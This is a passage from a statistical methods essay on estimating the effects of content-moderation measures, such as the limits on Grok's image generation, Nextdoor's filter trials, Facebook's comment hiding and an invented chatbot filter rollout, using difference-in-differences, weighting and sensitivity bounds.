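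Some overlap is likely. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator whom users targeted, said many of the accounts doing it were already verified subscribers. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that subscribers joined in the same craze. The daily limits on free users complicate the matching, because a free user who reached the limit every day would have a flat slope however keen they were. The closest match might be a subscriber whose interest had levelled off. As the craze faded, the subscriber's output would drop at once, while the free user could have stayed at the limit for some time.

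The slopes would also be noisy. Suppose an account makes two images a day on average, at random times, and the analyst fits a line to the first eight days of the surge, keeping the ninth as the baseline. The slope then has an error variance of 2/42, or about 0.048. If true slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 images a day, the reliability of the estimated slopes is 0.04/0.088, or roughly 0.46, so balancing on them would remove less than half of the bias from differing trends.

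Abuse is also concentrated among a few users. In the Delft sample, 839 users accounted for all the confirmed cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of them. If abuse was as concentrated in January, the estimate would depend heavily on what a few subscribers did that week, especially if the algorithm gave them large weights.

Persistence is doubtful because threats of punishment probably affected the groups differently. X has its subscribers' payment details, which in theory makes them easier to identify. As governments began to discuss investigations, subscribers may have become more cautious than free users would have been, which would make the craze seem to fade too quickly.

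Interference would push the estimate in the same direction. Grok posted its images publicly, and people copied what they saw. When free users' images vanished from the feed, subscribers had fewer to imitate. Suppose free users were making 10 images each and would have made 7 a few days later without the limit, but the limit cut them to 0. Subscribers also start at 10 but fall to 5, and the emptier feed accounts for 2 of the 5 lost images. The estimate is (0 − 10) − (5 − 10) = −5, while the true effect is 0 − 7 = −7.

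The analyst should also classify users as subscribers or non-subscribers by their status before the limit. People who subscribed on 9 January to keep making images were presumably among the most eager users, and moving them into the comparison group would change both groups' averages. They belong in the treated group, where they dilute the effect in the same way as Italian programmers who regained access to ChatGPT.

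This comparison could give a rough estimate of how many images the limit prevented over five days. It can't evaluate the wider restriction, because that one applied to subscribers too.

### The standalone app

Grok also has its own app and website, and neither restriction applied to them, according to Conger and colleagues. The app and website look like a natural comparison because the same company offered the same kind of tool to many of the same people.

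Nothing is known publicly about overlap, because nobody has published trends for the app. The two services attracted different uses. Images from the Grok account appear in public threads, whereas others can see images from the app only if the user shares a link. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics examined 2,000 Grok conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. A constant difference in levels would not bias the comparison. But a craze that depends on an audience could rise and collapse on X while private use hardly changed, so persistence is hard to believe even for users whose slopes matched.

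It's also unclear whether xAI could measure the outcome. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for a breakdown of harmful images, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to produce one for the standalone app.

The comparison service would also have to stay unchanged throughout. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports tests in which Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another. Away from the public account, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, a drop from 82% to 67%. With so few prompts, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 32 points to a rise of about 3. The companies did not answer when the reporters asked whether they had changed anything between the two tests.

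Tests like these avoid the problem of changing users, because the tester controls the requests. If someone had run the same prompts before and after 14 January, the difference would have measured the restriction's effect on Grok's responses. The number of abusive images people made also depends on how often they asked for them, which such a test doesn't measure.

Interference is the decisive objection to using the app as a comparison group, because people who could no longer make images on X could turn to the app instead. Some had already linked their accounts on the two services, and the "Edit Image" button on X opened the standalone service when it first appeared. Suppose abusive images fall from 100 to 40 on X and rise from 50 to 70 in the app because some users moved. The total fell by only 40, but the difference-in-differences estimate is −60 − 20 = −80, and the estimated reduction would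 be larger still if more users moved.

xAI could avoid this double counting by adding up each person's images across both services, at least for linked accounts. That would be a better outcome measure for any evaluation of the restrictions, but it leaves the app unavailable as a comparison group.

### Countries without location blocks

Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X's announcement of 14 January included location blocks as well as the filter on edits of real people, which applied to all users. The blocks prevented people from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. These places included Britain, according to TechSpot.

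Countries without location blocks were therefore only partly untreated, because their users also faced the editing restriction. Suppose abusive images would have stayed at 100 a day in each country without either measure. They fall to 10 where only the editing restriction applies and to 5 where both do. Comparing the countries gives an effect of −5, which is the correct estimate for adding the location block. The two measures together reduced abuse by 95 images a day, but this comparison can't measure the 90 that came from the editing restriction.

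For that narrower question, overlap is more plausible than in the other two comparisons. The craze was international, and a national daily count averages over many users, so its slope is much less noisy than a single account's. The comparison would have to leave out Indonesia and Malaysia because they had blocked Grok altogether a few days earlier.

The choice between counts and percentages matters a lot here because countries differ so much in size. If images halve everywhere as the craze fades, from 14,000 to 7,000 a day in a large country and from 1,400 to 700 in a small one, plain difference-in-differences gives an estimate of −6,300 images a day for a location block in the large country that had no effect. On a log scale the estimate is zero, so analysts should probably use logarithms both for balancing and for comparing changes, as long as no country's count is close to zero.

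Persistence is again the weakest point. X placed the blocks where the law was strictest, and users there were also hearing the most about the law. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, announced an investigation two days before the block. If British users stopped asking for such images because they feared prosecution, the analysis would wrongly attribute the decline to the block. Countries where regulators had opened investigations but X had not imposed a block would make a fairer comparison, but there may be too few to match Britain's trend.

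Interference should be milder than with the app, because most people don't change country to edit a picture. But posts on X cross borders, so fewer images from Britain could slightly weaken the craze elsewhere, which would make the block look less effective than it was.

Researchers outside X cannot currently make this comparison. X did not specify every jurisdiction where it applied the blocks, so they cannot assign every country to a group. They would also need counts of requests by country, and in late 2025 X declined the Delft team's application for research access to its data.

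## Nextdoor's randomised trials of a content filter

A platform can create a comparison group by switching a filter on for a random half of its users. Because the split is random, the two halves' outcomes would have changed in the same way without the filter, apart from random error. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, did this twice. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports both trials, each with 50,000 users with the filter and 50,000 without it.

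### A weak filter and a strong one

The first trial ran in the United States in 2022 and covered comments under posts. The filter hid a comment only after a member had reported it as hurtful or harmful and a model had predicted that moderators would vote to remove it. By then many people had already read it. In the 30 days after entering the trial, users with the filter saw 12% fewer offensive comments than the control group. The researchers found no significant effect on the other eleven measures, which covered visits, the content people viewed, and the posts, comments and reactions they made.

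The second trial began in November 2023 in four English-speaking countries and removed the delay. Google's Perspective API, a tool that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, scored posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared, and the filter hid anything that scored 0.70 or more. Over 60 days, users with the filter saw 95% fewer offensive posts and about 70% fewer offensive comments than the control group. Again, the filter had no significant effect on visits or on how much people viewed or posted.

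Only one of the thirteen other measures in the second trial changed significantly. The average toxicity of the comments people viewed fell by 4.8% with the filter and by 2.6% without it (p = 0.005). The filter lowers this average directly by hiding the most toxic comments, so the result is little evidence of a change in behaviour.

The first trial estimated the filter's effect on visits precisely, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% fewer sessions to 0.4% more. The estimate for people's own abuse is much less precise, because very few users wrote any offensive comments. Comparing the two groups after enrolment gives an interval from roughly a quarter fewer offensive comments to over 40% more. Grüning and Katsaros also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. These favoured no effect, but they came from random subsamples of only 1,000 users. In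 the second trial, the same calculation favoured no effect on views of offensive comments, even though the filter had cut those views by 70%.

The researchers argue that the second trial rules out a weak filter as the reason for the null results. The trial does rule out a filter that misses most offensive posts, but such posts made up only about 0.06% of all the posts people viewed. The filter removed roughly one post view in 1,900 and one comment view in 570, which may have been too little abuse for its removal to matter. *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2025) reports an experiment that hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms, and their own posts became less toxic.

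The Nextdoor trials randomised which users had offensive content hidden from their feeds. The filter hid an offensive post from those users whichever group its author was in. If authors post less abuse when they lose part of their audience, they did so in both groups, and comparing the groups would miss that reduction. A filter for everyone could therefore reduce abuse by more than the trials measured.

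### What a before-and-after comparison would have found

These are the averages per user in the first trial, for the 30 days before and after enrolment:

| Outcome | Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Filter | 23.434 | 25.271 | +1.837 |
| Sessions | Control | 23.018 | 24.990 | +1.972 |
| Offensive comments viewed | Filter | 2.294 | 2.070 | −0.224 |
| Offensive comments viewed | Control | 2.251 | 2.354 | +0.103 |

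Visits rose by 8% among users who had the filter, but they rose slightly more among users who didn't. The difference-in-differences estimate is 1.837 − 1.972 = −0.135 sessions, which is indistinguishable from zero. Without the control group, Nextdoor could have reported the 8% rise as an effect of the filter.

For offensive comments, the before-and-after comparison understates the filter's effect by nearly a third. Views fell by 0.224 in the filtered group, but they would probably have risen by about 0.103 without the filter, so the estimated effect is −0.327.

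Comparing the groups only after enrolment can also mislead, even in a randomised trial. In the second trial, the control group was already writing more comments before enrolment, with an average of 0.462 per user against 0.358 in the filtered group, probably because a few very prolific commenters happened to be in the control group. After enrolment the averages were 0.467 and 0.354, so a comparison of these alone would suggest that the filter reduced comments by 24%. Difference-in-differences removes the starting gap and gives an estimate of −0.009 comments per user.

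### Enrolment triggered by a visit

In the first trial, Nextdoor enrolled members when they visited a thread containing a comment the filter could hide, and in the second when they visited any part of the site. Everyone was therefore active on the day they enrolled, which produced a spike in activity in both the treatment and control groups. Because the trials were randomised, the spike cancels out when the two groups are compared.

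In a study without randomisation, only the treated users would have the spike, and it would distort their fitted slopes just as a temporary peak in flagged requests does. Suppose they normally visit twice a week but make one extra visit, which triggers enrolment, in the last week before the filter. Weekly readings of 2, 2, 2 and 3 give a slope of 0.3. If the treated users then return to two visits while the weighted comparison users gain another 0.3, the estimated effect is (2 − 3) − 0.3 = −1.3 visits, even though the filter did nothing.

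Leaving out the day of enrolment only partly solves the problem. People often use a neighbourhood site in bursts, perhaps because of a burglary or a lost dog, so the days just before enrolment may be unusually busy too. The treated users' activity would then fall after enrolment through regression to the mean.

People who rarely visit create the opposite error. In a subsample of 40,000 users from the second trial, 27,542 had not visited Nextdoor in the 30 days before enrolment. Their past slopes over that month were all zero, and an analyst could easily find inactive members outside the trial with the same slope. But the users in the trial had just come back. If they then averaged one visit a week while the inactive members stayed away, the filter would seem to have added a visit a week. Overlap looks perfect in this example, but the estimate is wrong because persistence fails.

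The best remedy is to apply the same entry rule to the comparison group. For a filter like the one in the first trial, the analyst would start each comparison user's record on the day they first opened a thread containing a comment that the filter would have hidden, and would leave out users who never did. This requires the platform to score content even for people who don't have the filter.

### Hidden and deleted comments on Facebook

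*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied a comment filter that Facebook had not randomised. A classifier scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook usually hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. The study used regression discontinuity, which here means comparing comments just below a threshold with those just above it. These comments should be nearly identical, so a sudden difference in what happened next is probably an effect of the moderation.

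The thresholds were not absolute, because users could report comments below them and other systems could exempt comments above them. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share of comments that Facebook acted on:

$$\text{effect at the threshold}=\frac{\text{jump in the outcome}}{\text{jump in the share hidden or deleted}}.$$

If the share of hidden comments rises from 10% to 60% at the threshold and later violations fall by 0.05 per user, the estimated effect of hiding a comment is −0.05/0.5 = −0.1.

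Using 412 million comments from the summer of 2022, the researchers estimated how hiding or deleting one comment changed the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. The 95% intervals are in brackets:

| Later comments hidden or deleted | After hiding | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| By the same user within 7 days (first-time offenders) | 0.007 (−0.011 to 0.026) | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) |
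| In the same thread (20 or fewer earlier comments) | 0.023 (−0.096 to 0.142) | −0.946 (−1.59 to −0.299) |

Hiding a comment on Facebook had no significant effect, as on Nextdoor. First-time offenders just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 later violations, and deletion roughly halved that number. Grüning and Katsaros suggest that the difference comes from the warning Facebook sends when it deletes a comment, since people don't know when it hides one. This is plausible, but deletion also stops everyone from reading the comment, and it applies to comments with higher scores. Neither study separates these explanations.

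The Facebook study followed people whose comments were hidden and the threads they wrote in, while the Nextdoor trials followed people who saw less offensive content. Together, these null results make it less likely that quietly hiding content changes behaviour much, though Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could measure effects only at the thresholds Facebook had chosen.

Regression discontinuity is a better choice than entropy balancing when a platform restricts every user above a fixed score, because it needs data only on users close to that score.

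### Testing trend weights against a known answer

Researchers can also use a randomised trial to test another method, an approach called a within-study comparison. They keep the treated group, discard the randomised controls and build a weighted comparison group from people outside the trial. If the method works, its estimate should be close to the trial's.

No published study appears to have checked entropy balancing on outcome slopes against a randomised trial. The nearest tests use data from a US job-training programme of the 1970s. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the programme's randomised controls with people from national surveys and found that the methods of the time often failed to recover the experimental result. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) concludes that such methods sometimes succeed and that researchers now have better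 tools for judging when.

Hainmueller used entropy balancing on these data to compare 185 trainees with 15,992 survey respondents. In the experiment, training raised yearly earnings by $1,794 (95% interval $551 to $3,038). The unadjusted comparison gave −$8,506, and entropy balancing gave $1,571 ($97 to $3,044). The weights matched average earnings in both 1974 and 1975, among other characteristics, so they also matched the average change between those years. The result is encouraging for balancing past outcomes, but a single yearly change is a very short trend, and the weights matched earnings levels as well as the change.

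The earnings study in *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons* used the same people. For changes in earnings since 1975, the experimental estimate is $1,529. Entropy balancing gave $1,468 with forecasts trained on later outcomes. With forecasts based only on earlier data, it gave $412 when the weights balanced forecast earnings and $930 when they balanced forecast changes. The experimental estimate has a standard error of $714, so its 95% interval runs from about $130 to $2,930. All of these figures fall within that interval, so the trial is too small to show which method is best.

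*The validity of causal claims with repeated measures designs* (Anglin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) compared difference-in-differences with a randomised experiment on Medicaid patients in three states. The average bias was below 0.01 standard deviations, and it was smaller when past trends looked parallel. Models that adjusted for past trends as well as past averages were slightly more biased and less precise than those that adjusted only for averages. The models used regression rather than weights, but the result suggests that adjusting for trends can make an estimate worse when the plain comparison already works well.

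The most relevant test on a platform is less encouraging. Twitter had run a randomised trial of a filter that hid low-quality notifications unless users turned it off. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) compared users who kept the filter with users who turned it off. They weighted the users who turned it off by their estimated odds of keeping it, which gives weights of the same mathematical form as entropy balancing. The weights balanced nearly all of twelve characteristics, such as account age and number of followers. Compared with the trial, however, this and the three other methods they tried overstated how much the filter reduced the blocking of strangers by a factor of 2.5 to 5. In three similar tests of personalised notifications, emails and timelines, every method got the direction of the effect wrong.

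Milli and colleagues did not balance recent activity, because users who never turned the filter off had no date to measure it from. Their study therefore doesn't test trend weighting, but it shows that a comparison group matched on many recorded characteristics can still produce a badly wrong estimate, especially when users choose their own treatment.

Nextdoor's data would allow a more direct test. Grüning and Katsaros have published the data from both trials, and the first trial has daily records for every participant from 1 July to 30 November 2022. People entered it in five waves, the first starting on 10 August and the last on 12 October. An analyst could take the filtered users from the first wave, ignore their randomised controls and compare them with members of the last wave until that wave entered the trial. The analyst would calculate the slopes from July and early August, and could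 check the estimates for August and September against the first wave's randomised controls.

The entry rule would need particular care because the first wave has an enrolment spike in August and the last wave does not. The analyst could start each comparison user's record on the day they first viewed an offensive comment after 10 August, as a rough substitute for the visit that would have enrolled them. Repeating the test without this correction would show how much error the spike causes.

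## Checking persistence and overlap in a staged filter rollout

Few companies have a randomised trial to check their estimates against, so most analysts would have to test the method's assumptions with ordinary logs. The following study and all its numbers are invented, but a real analyst could take the same steps.

A chatbot company builds a filter that blocks harmful role-play requests. It switches the filter on in 12 countries at the start of month 13 and in 28 others three months later. The order depends only on when the company's lawyers finish reviewing each country's rules. The analyst has logs for the 12 months before the launch and follows 10,000 frequent role-play users in each country, all of whom opened their accounts before month 1.

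### Fixing the outcome and its classifier

The outcome is the number of harmful requests an account makes in a month, which averages about 20. A classifier (a model that sorts requests into harmful and harmless) counts them. It must score requests before the filter acts on them, because if the logs kept only the requests that got through, the count would fall even if users kept making the same requests.

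The analyst should use one version of the classifier throughout, rescoring all 15 months if the company retrains it in month 14. Accounts that become inactive count as zero, since dropping them would hide the filter's effect on people who left because of it.

Companies often test a feature on some users before launching it, so the test period belongs to neither "before" nor "after". The petition site Change.org tested its AI writing tool on an unknown share of users for 26 weeks, so *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* excluded those weeks from its estimates. The chatbot company ran no such test.

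### Slopes, overlap and weights

The analyst fits a line to each account's readings for months 1 to 9 and sets months 10 to 12 aside. Harmful requests rose by an average of 1.0 a month in the treated accounts and 0.2 in the comparison accounts. If requests arrive at random times, each slope has an error variance of 20/60, or about 0.33. The real slopes have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, which gives a reliability of 0.75.

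An analyst can check this figure without assuming that requests arrive at random by fitting one line to each account's odd months and another to its even months. If the reliability is 0.75, the two slopes should correlate at about 0.58 across accounts. If the measured differences between accounts were all noise, the correlation would be close to zero.

Next, the analyst plots both groups' slopes on the same axes and examines the upper end. About 5,000 treated accounts and 2,100 comparison accounts have measured slopes above 3. But noise has widened both distributions, and if the real slopes are normally distributed, only about 2,700 treated accounts and 700 comparison accounts were really growing that fast. The analyst should also check which countries the fast-growing comparison accounts come from, because 700 accounts in one country would be a much weaker basis for comparison than 700 spread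 over 20.

The entropy weights then raise the comparison group's average slope from 0.2 to 1.0. An account's weight rises by a factor of about 1.8 for each extra request per month in its past growth rate. The effective sample size falls from 280,000 accounts to about 173,000, or 62% of the original.

Because the company chose countries rather than accounts, the analyst should also add up the weights within each country and apply the same formula to the totals. Suppose this gives an effective number of 18 out of 28 comparison countries. If it were two or three, the estimate would depend on what happened in those countries that month, however many accounts they contained.

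### Clustering the errors by country

Between months 12 and 13, harmful requests per account fall by 3.2 in the treated group and rise by 0.8 in the weighted comparison group, so the estimated effect is −4.0. Without weighting, they rise by 0.2 in the comparison group, which would give an estimate of −3.4. The weighted estimate is also −4.0 in months 14 and 15, measured from month 12.

If the analyst treats all the accounts as independent, the standard error is about 0.024. But accounts in one country share holidays, news and local crazes. Suppose these shared events move a country's average by a random amount each month, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is then about

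$$0.6\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{1}{18}}\approx 0.22,$$

nine times as large. The 95% interval runs from about −4.5 to −3.5. Adding more accounts in the same 40 countries would hardly narrow it.

Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating each country, not each account, as an independent unit. Roth and colleagues recommend clustering at the level at which treatment is independently assigned, which isn't always the country. If the lawyers had cleared the whole European Union in one review and nine of the 12 treated countries were members, the company would have made only four separate decisions about the 12 countries.

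With so few treated clusters, the usual formulas are unreliable, because they assume the average of the clusters' shocks is roughly normal. Roth and colleagues describe an alternative that estimates the distribution of shocks from the many untreated clusters and applies it to the few treated ones. This works only if both kinds of cluster have similar shocks, which is doubtful when the treated countries are much larger than the others.

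The Change.org study had even fewer clusters. It compared the United States, Britain and Canada, which got the full tool in October 2023, with Australia, which got it eleven weeks later. New Zealand and India also got it later, but the researchers excluded them from the main comparison because their earlier trends were too different. They clustered errors by month, and by country only as a robustness check. Clustering by month does not account for an event that affects Australian petitions for the whole eleven weeks, and four countries are too few for clustering by country to work well.

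This probably doesn't matter for the length of petitions, which rose by 54 words from a median of 110. It matters more for the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days, which fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with an interval for the change from −6.4 to 1.3.

### Why matching pre-trends are no evidence

After weighting, both groups in the invented study have an average slope of exactly 1.0 over months 1 to 9. A test for different pre-trends would give a p-value near 1, as in the Medicare study by Cefalu and colleagues. The match is not evidence of persistence, because the algorithm chose the weights to produce it. If the analyst replaced every reading in the logs with a random number, the algorithm would still make the average slopes equal as long as the treated average lay within the comparison accounts' range.

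The unweighted gap of 0.8 requests a month is more informative, because it shows how large a difference the weighting has to remove. To check whether the match would have lasted, the analyst needs data from months that were not used to choose the weights.

### The hold-out test

In a hold-out test, the analyst fits the weights on months 1 to 9 and then checks whether the groups keep moving together in months 10 to 12. Nobody has the filter yet, so any divergence is an error of the method.

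| Change in harmful requests per account | Treated | Unweighted comparison | Weighted comparison | Divergence after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 10 to month 11 | +1.1 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Month 11 to month 12 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.1 |

The table leaves out the change from month 9 to month 10 because month 9 helped to determine the weights. The weighted comparison accounts have a measured slope of 1.0 but a real slope of about 0.8, because a quarter of the variation in measured slopes is noise. With nine readings, a measured slope that is 0.2 too steep means, on average, that the last reading is 0.8 too high. The weighted group would therefore appear not to grow in month 10, and the analyst would see a divergence of about 1.0 that is mostly regression to the mean.

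Weighting reduced the average divergence between the groups from 0.8 to 0.25 a month, close to the 0.2 expected from the reliability of the slopes. This is good evidence that the weights captured real differences in growth. If the divergence had stayed at 0.8, there would be no reason to prefer the weighted estimate, however well the slopes matched in months 1 to 9.

The analyst should report the divergences whatever they are and use their size to judge how wrong the estimate could be, rather than treat the test as pass or fail. Each divergence has a standard error of about 0.22, so even the larger one is not significantly different from zero, and a real drift of 0.2 a month would usually go undetected. Going ahead only after a pass could also make the bias worse, as Roth found for ordinary pre-trend tests.

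Two monthly changes are also very few. The analyst could fit the weights on months 1 to 6 and test them on later months, but the slopes would then have a reliability of only 0.47, so these weights would look worse than the ones in use. A second year of logs would be much more useful because it would allow a longer hold-out period, which could cover the same season as the months after the launch.

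Even with more data, the hold-out test only shows whether the groups moved together in ordinary months. A craze or a new competitor could still make them diverge later.

### Rambachan and Roth's bounds

Rambachan and Roth turn past divergences into a range for the effect. Let $d_t$ be the amount by which the treated group would outgrow the comparison group in month $t$ without the filter, where $t$ is 1 for the first month after the launch and zero or less for the months before it. Their "relative magnitudes" restriction assumes that the groups never diverge by more in one month after the change than some multiple $\bar M$ of the largest monthly divergence before it:

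$$|d_t|\le \bar M D\ \text{ for every } t\ge 1,\qquad\text{where } D=\max_{t\le 0}|d_t|.$$

The largest monthly divergence in the hold-out was 0.4. If later divergences are no larger, so that $\bar M=1$, the bias is at most 0.4 in the first month. The second month can add another 0.4 in the same direction, and so can the third. After $k$ months, the bias is at most $0.4k\bar M$, and zero enters the range when this reaches 4:

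| Months after the launch | Largest bias if $\bar M=1$ | Range for the effect | Multiple at which zero enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −4.4 to −3.6 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −4.8 to −3.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −5.2 to −2.8 | 3.3 |

The estimate is −4 every month, but the evidence for an effect weakens over time. By the third month, divergences of about 1.3 a month in the same direction could explain the whole estimate.

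Rambachan and Roth suggest $\bar M=1$ as a natural starting point when there are similar numbers of periods before and after. Here the analyst has two hold-out changes and three months of effects. The largest of three divergences will tend to exceed the largest of two, so it would be sensible to allow for an $\bar M$ somewhat above 1.

These ranges don't include sampling error. Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals do, and they also allow for uncertainty about the past divergences. The instructions for their free software, HonestDiD, use the example of how expanding Medicaid in some US states in 2014 affected the share of low-income childless adults who have health insurance. With a multiple of 1, the 95% interval for the first year's effect is a rise of 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points. With a multiple of 2, it runs from −0.1 to 8.8, so the evidence for a rise holds for multiples up to just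 under 2.

By that standard, the filter's 10 in the first month is very high, even though sampling error would lower it somewhat. Whether it is high enough depends on what else might happen. Roth and colleagues note that if a policy starts at the beginning of an unusually severe recession, a violation twice as large as any earlier one may be quite plausible. Platforms can be far more volatile than insurance markets. Grok's public image output rose fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next, which no one could have predicted from two quiet months of hold-out data.

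Rambachan and Roth also propose a "smoothness" restriction for groups that drift apart steadily. It limits how much the monthly divergence can change from one month to the next. Suppose the treated accounts outgrow the weighted comparison accounts by 0.2 a month because of noise in the slopes. If the monthly divergence stays at 0.2, the bias after three months is 0.6 and the true effect is −4.6. If it can change by up to 0.1 each month, the bias is between 0 and 1.2 and the effect is between −5.2 and −4.0. Smoothness seems better for leftover differences in slope, and relative magnitudes for crazes and outages.

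### When the comparison group leaves its own past trend

Both restrictions are based on past divergences *between* the groups, so they don't account for anything unusual that happens in the comparison group after the launch. Leavitt (2026) argues in *Beyond Pretrends* that this can make a fragile result look robust.

Suppose that in month 13 the weighted comparison group had risen by 3 instead of 0.8, and the treated group had fallen by only 1. The estimate is still −1 − 3 = −4, and the hold-out is unchanged, so zero still enters the range at a multiple of 10. But the treated accounts had been rising by about 1 a month. If that rise would have continued without the filter, the effect is −1 − 1 = −2, half the estimate. In the original version, the treated group's earlier trend and the comparison group's change both imply a rise of about 1, so either gives nearly the same effect.

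Leavitt therefore proposes measuring possible violations against the largest gap between the comparison group's change and alternative predictions, such as the treated group's own earlier changes. In the altered example, the largest gap is 3 − 0.9 = 2.1. The range then includes zero once the multiple reaches 4/2.1, or about 1.9, instead of 10.

A jump in the comparison group can be consistent with persistence, which allows for events that affect both groups equally. For example, a new role-play craze may have begun everywhere in month 13. But the estimate now relies on the craze being equally strong in the treated countries. The analyst could check this with a measure the filter doesn't affect, such as the number of harmless role-play requests. If those requests jumped in the comparison countries but not in the treated ones, the comparison group is probably misleading.

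### Does the theory cover weighted comparisons?

Rambachan and Roth's bounds require that the estimates be approximately normal in large samples and that the intervention have no effect before it starts. They say their approach can handle methods that adjust for differences in background characteristics. According to Roth and colleagues, the bounds work whenever an analyst has an effect estimate and a placebo estimate and is willing to use the placebo estimate to bound the bias in the effect estimate. *Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the guide to the statistical package fect, already applies the bounds to other estimators for repeated measurements.

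Using the bounds with weights fitted to past outcomes is still an adaptation of the method. If the analyst balanced every first difference and then entered the weighted pre-trends into the formula, all the past divergences would be zero by construction, and the range for the effect would shrink to exactly −4 whatever multiple they chose. Using hold-out months instead restores the method's logic, because nothing forces the groups to match in those months.

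The arithmetic in the table of bounds follows from the assumption about later divergences. The confidence intervals are less certain because they must account for the estimation of the weights. One reasonable approach is to resample countries with replacement, separately within each group, and repeat every step from slopes to effects for each sample. The results show how the hold-out divergences and the effect estimates vary together, which HonestDiD needs as an input. But no published proof shows that this procedure is valid in this setting, and with 12 treated countries the normal approximation may be rough.

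The analyst should also use the same weights for the hold-out and the final estimate, as the invented study does. Refitting the slopes on months 1 to 11 would raise their reliability from 0.75 to 0.85, but the final estimate would then use weights that the hold-out had not tested.

### Harms too rare to give an account a trend

The users in the invented study made 20 harmful requests a month, but many of the harms that worry companies most are far rarer. Suppose an average account asks for help with a violent crime 0.02 times a month, or about once in four years. Even if real trends varied between accounts by 5% of that rate per month, the reliability of slopes measured over nine months would be about 0.003. Balancing those slopes would do almost nothing to balance the real trends, however many accounts the analyst had.

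Adding up each country's accounts makes the measured trends more reliable. With 10,000 accounts, a country has about 200 such requests a month. If countries' real trends vary by 3% a month, the reliability is about 0.92. But the comparison group shrinks from 280,000 accounts to 28 countries, which makes it harder to find weights that match the treated group without relying on a few countries. For the rarest harms, even national counts would be mostly noise, and testing the filter directly with a fixed set of prompts would probably be more informative.

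### A model update on the same day

Companies often release several changes together. If the chatbot company also launches a new model in all 40 countries in month 13, the new model's effect cancels out only if it is the same in both groups. If the new model comes with the filter and reaches only the 12 treated countries, the −4 is the combined effect of the filter and the model, and no choice of weights can separate them. The hold-out test can't detect either problem, because both changes come after it ends.

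Launching the filter in different countries on different dates would help separate its effect from other changes. If harmful requests drop in each country when that country gets the filter, a model released everywhere on one day is an unlikely explanation. The analyst should also ask the engineers for a list of everything that changed that month, which is probably more effective than a statistical test.

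### A filter that changes how harm is measured

Users who meet a filter often reword their requests. Suppose each treated account makes 20 harmful requests a month before and after the launch. The classifier detects 90% of them at first, but only 72% once people start using coded language. The detected count falls from 18 to 14.4, so the filter would seem to have prevented 3.6 requests per account each month, even though users made as many harmful requests as before.

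The number of requests can also rise without any new demand, because someone who used to ask once may try five different wordings before giving up. Counting the days on which an account made at least one harmful request would reduce this problem.

To detect coded language, people need to read a random sample of requests from both groups and both periods without knowing which group or period each request came from. The sample has to include requests that the classifier rated harmless, because those include the harmful ones it missed. In the example, dividing each count by the share of harmful requests the classifier catches would give 20 before and 20 after.

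### Interference and three deepfake forums

A filter can also move harm to places the analyst isn't measuring, or into the comparison group. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* looked for this kind of movement after two events in 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalises publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for such images, shut down after losing a critical service provider.

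Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the events as a single intervention and followed three other forums for 48 weeks: 4chan and two they call Website A and Website B. For each section that contained synthetic sexual images, they built a synthetic control from sections of the same forum devoted to other pornography. They counted weekly posts and, where they could, newly active contributors, defined as people who had not posted in the previous two months.

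The p-values come from repeating the analysis for each comparison section as if it were the treated one, then ranking the results by how much worse the prediction became after the intervention. If the section that was actually treated ranks first among $N$, the p-value is $1/N$, the lowest possible value.

| Series | Average weekly difference from synthetic control | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
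|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, posts | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active contributors to that tag | +11 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, posts on the requests board | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

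Relative to their earlier prediction errors, five of the seven series rose more than any comparison section did. The 4chan test had only ten series in all, so it could not have produced a p-value below 0.1, however large the rise. The paper still describes the 4chan rise as significant, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

The timing also makes the cause uncertain. Activity on Website A began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Users may have been anticipating the law, but 16 March was also a British deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start of the intervention to that date, the average rise in posts was about the same, at 763 a week. 4chan had been offline from 14 to 25 April, so activity there rose while users were still returning, possibly to some boards faster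 than others.

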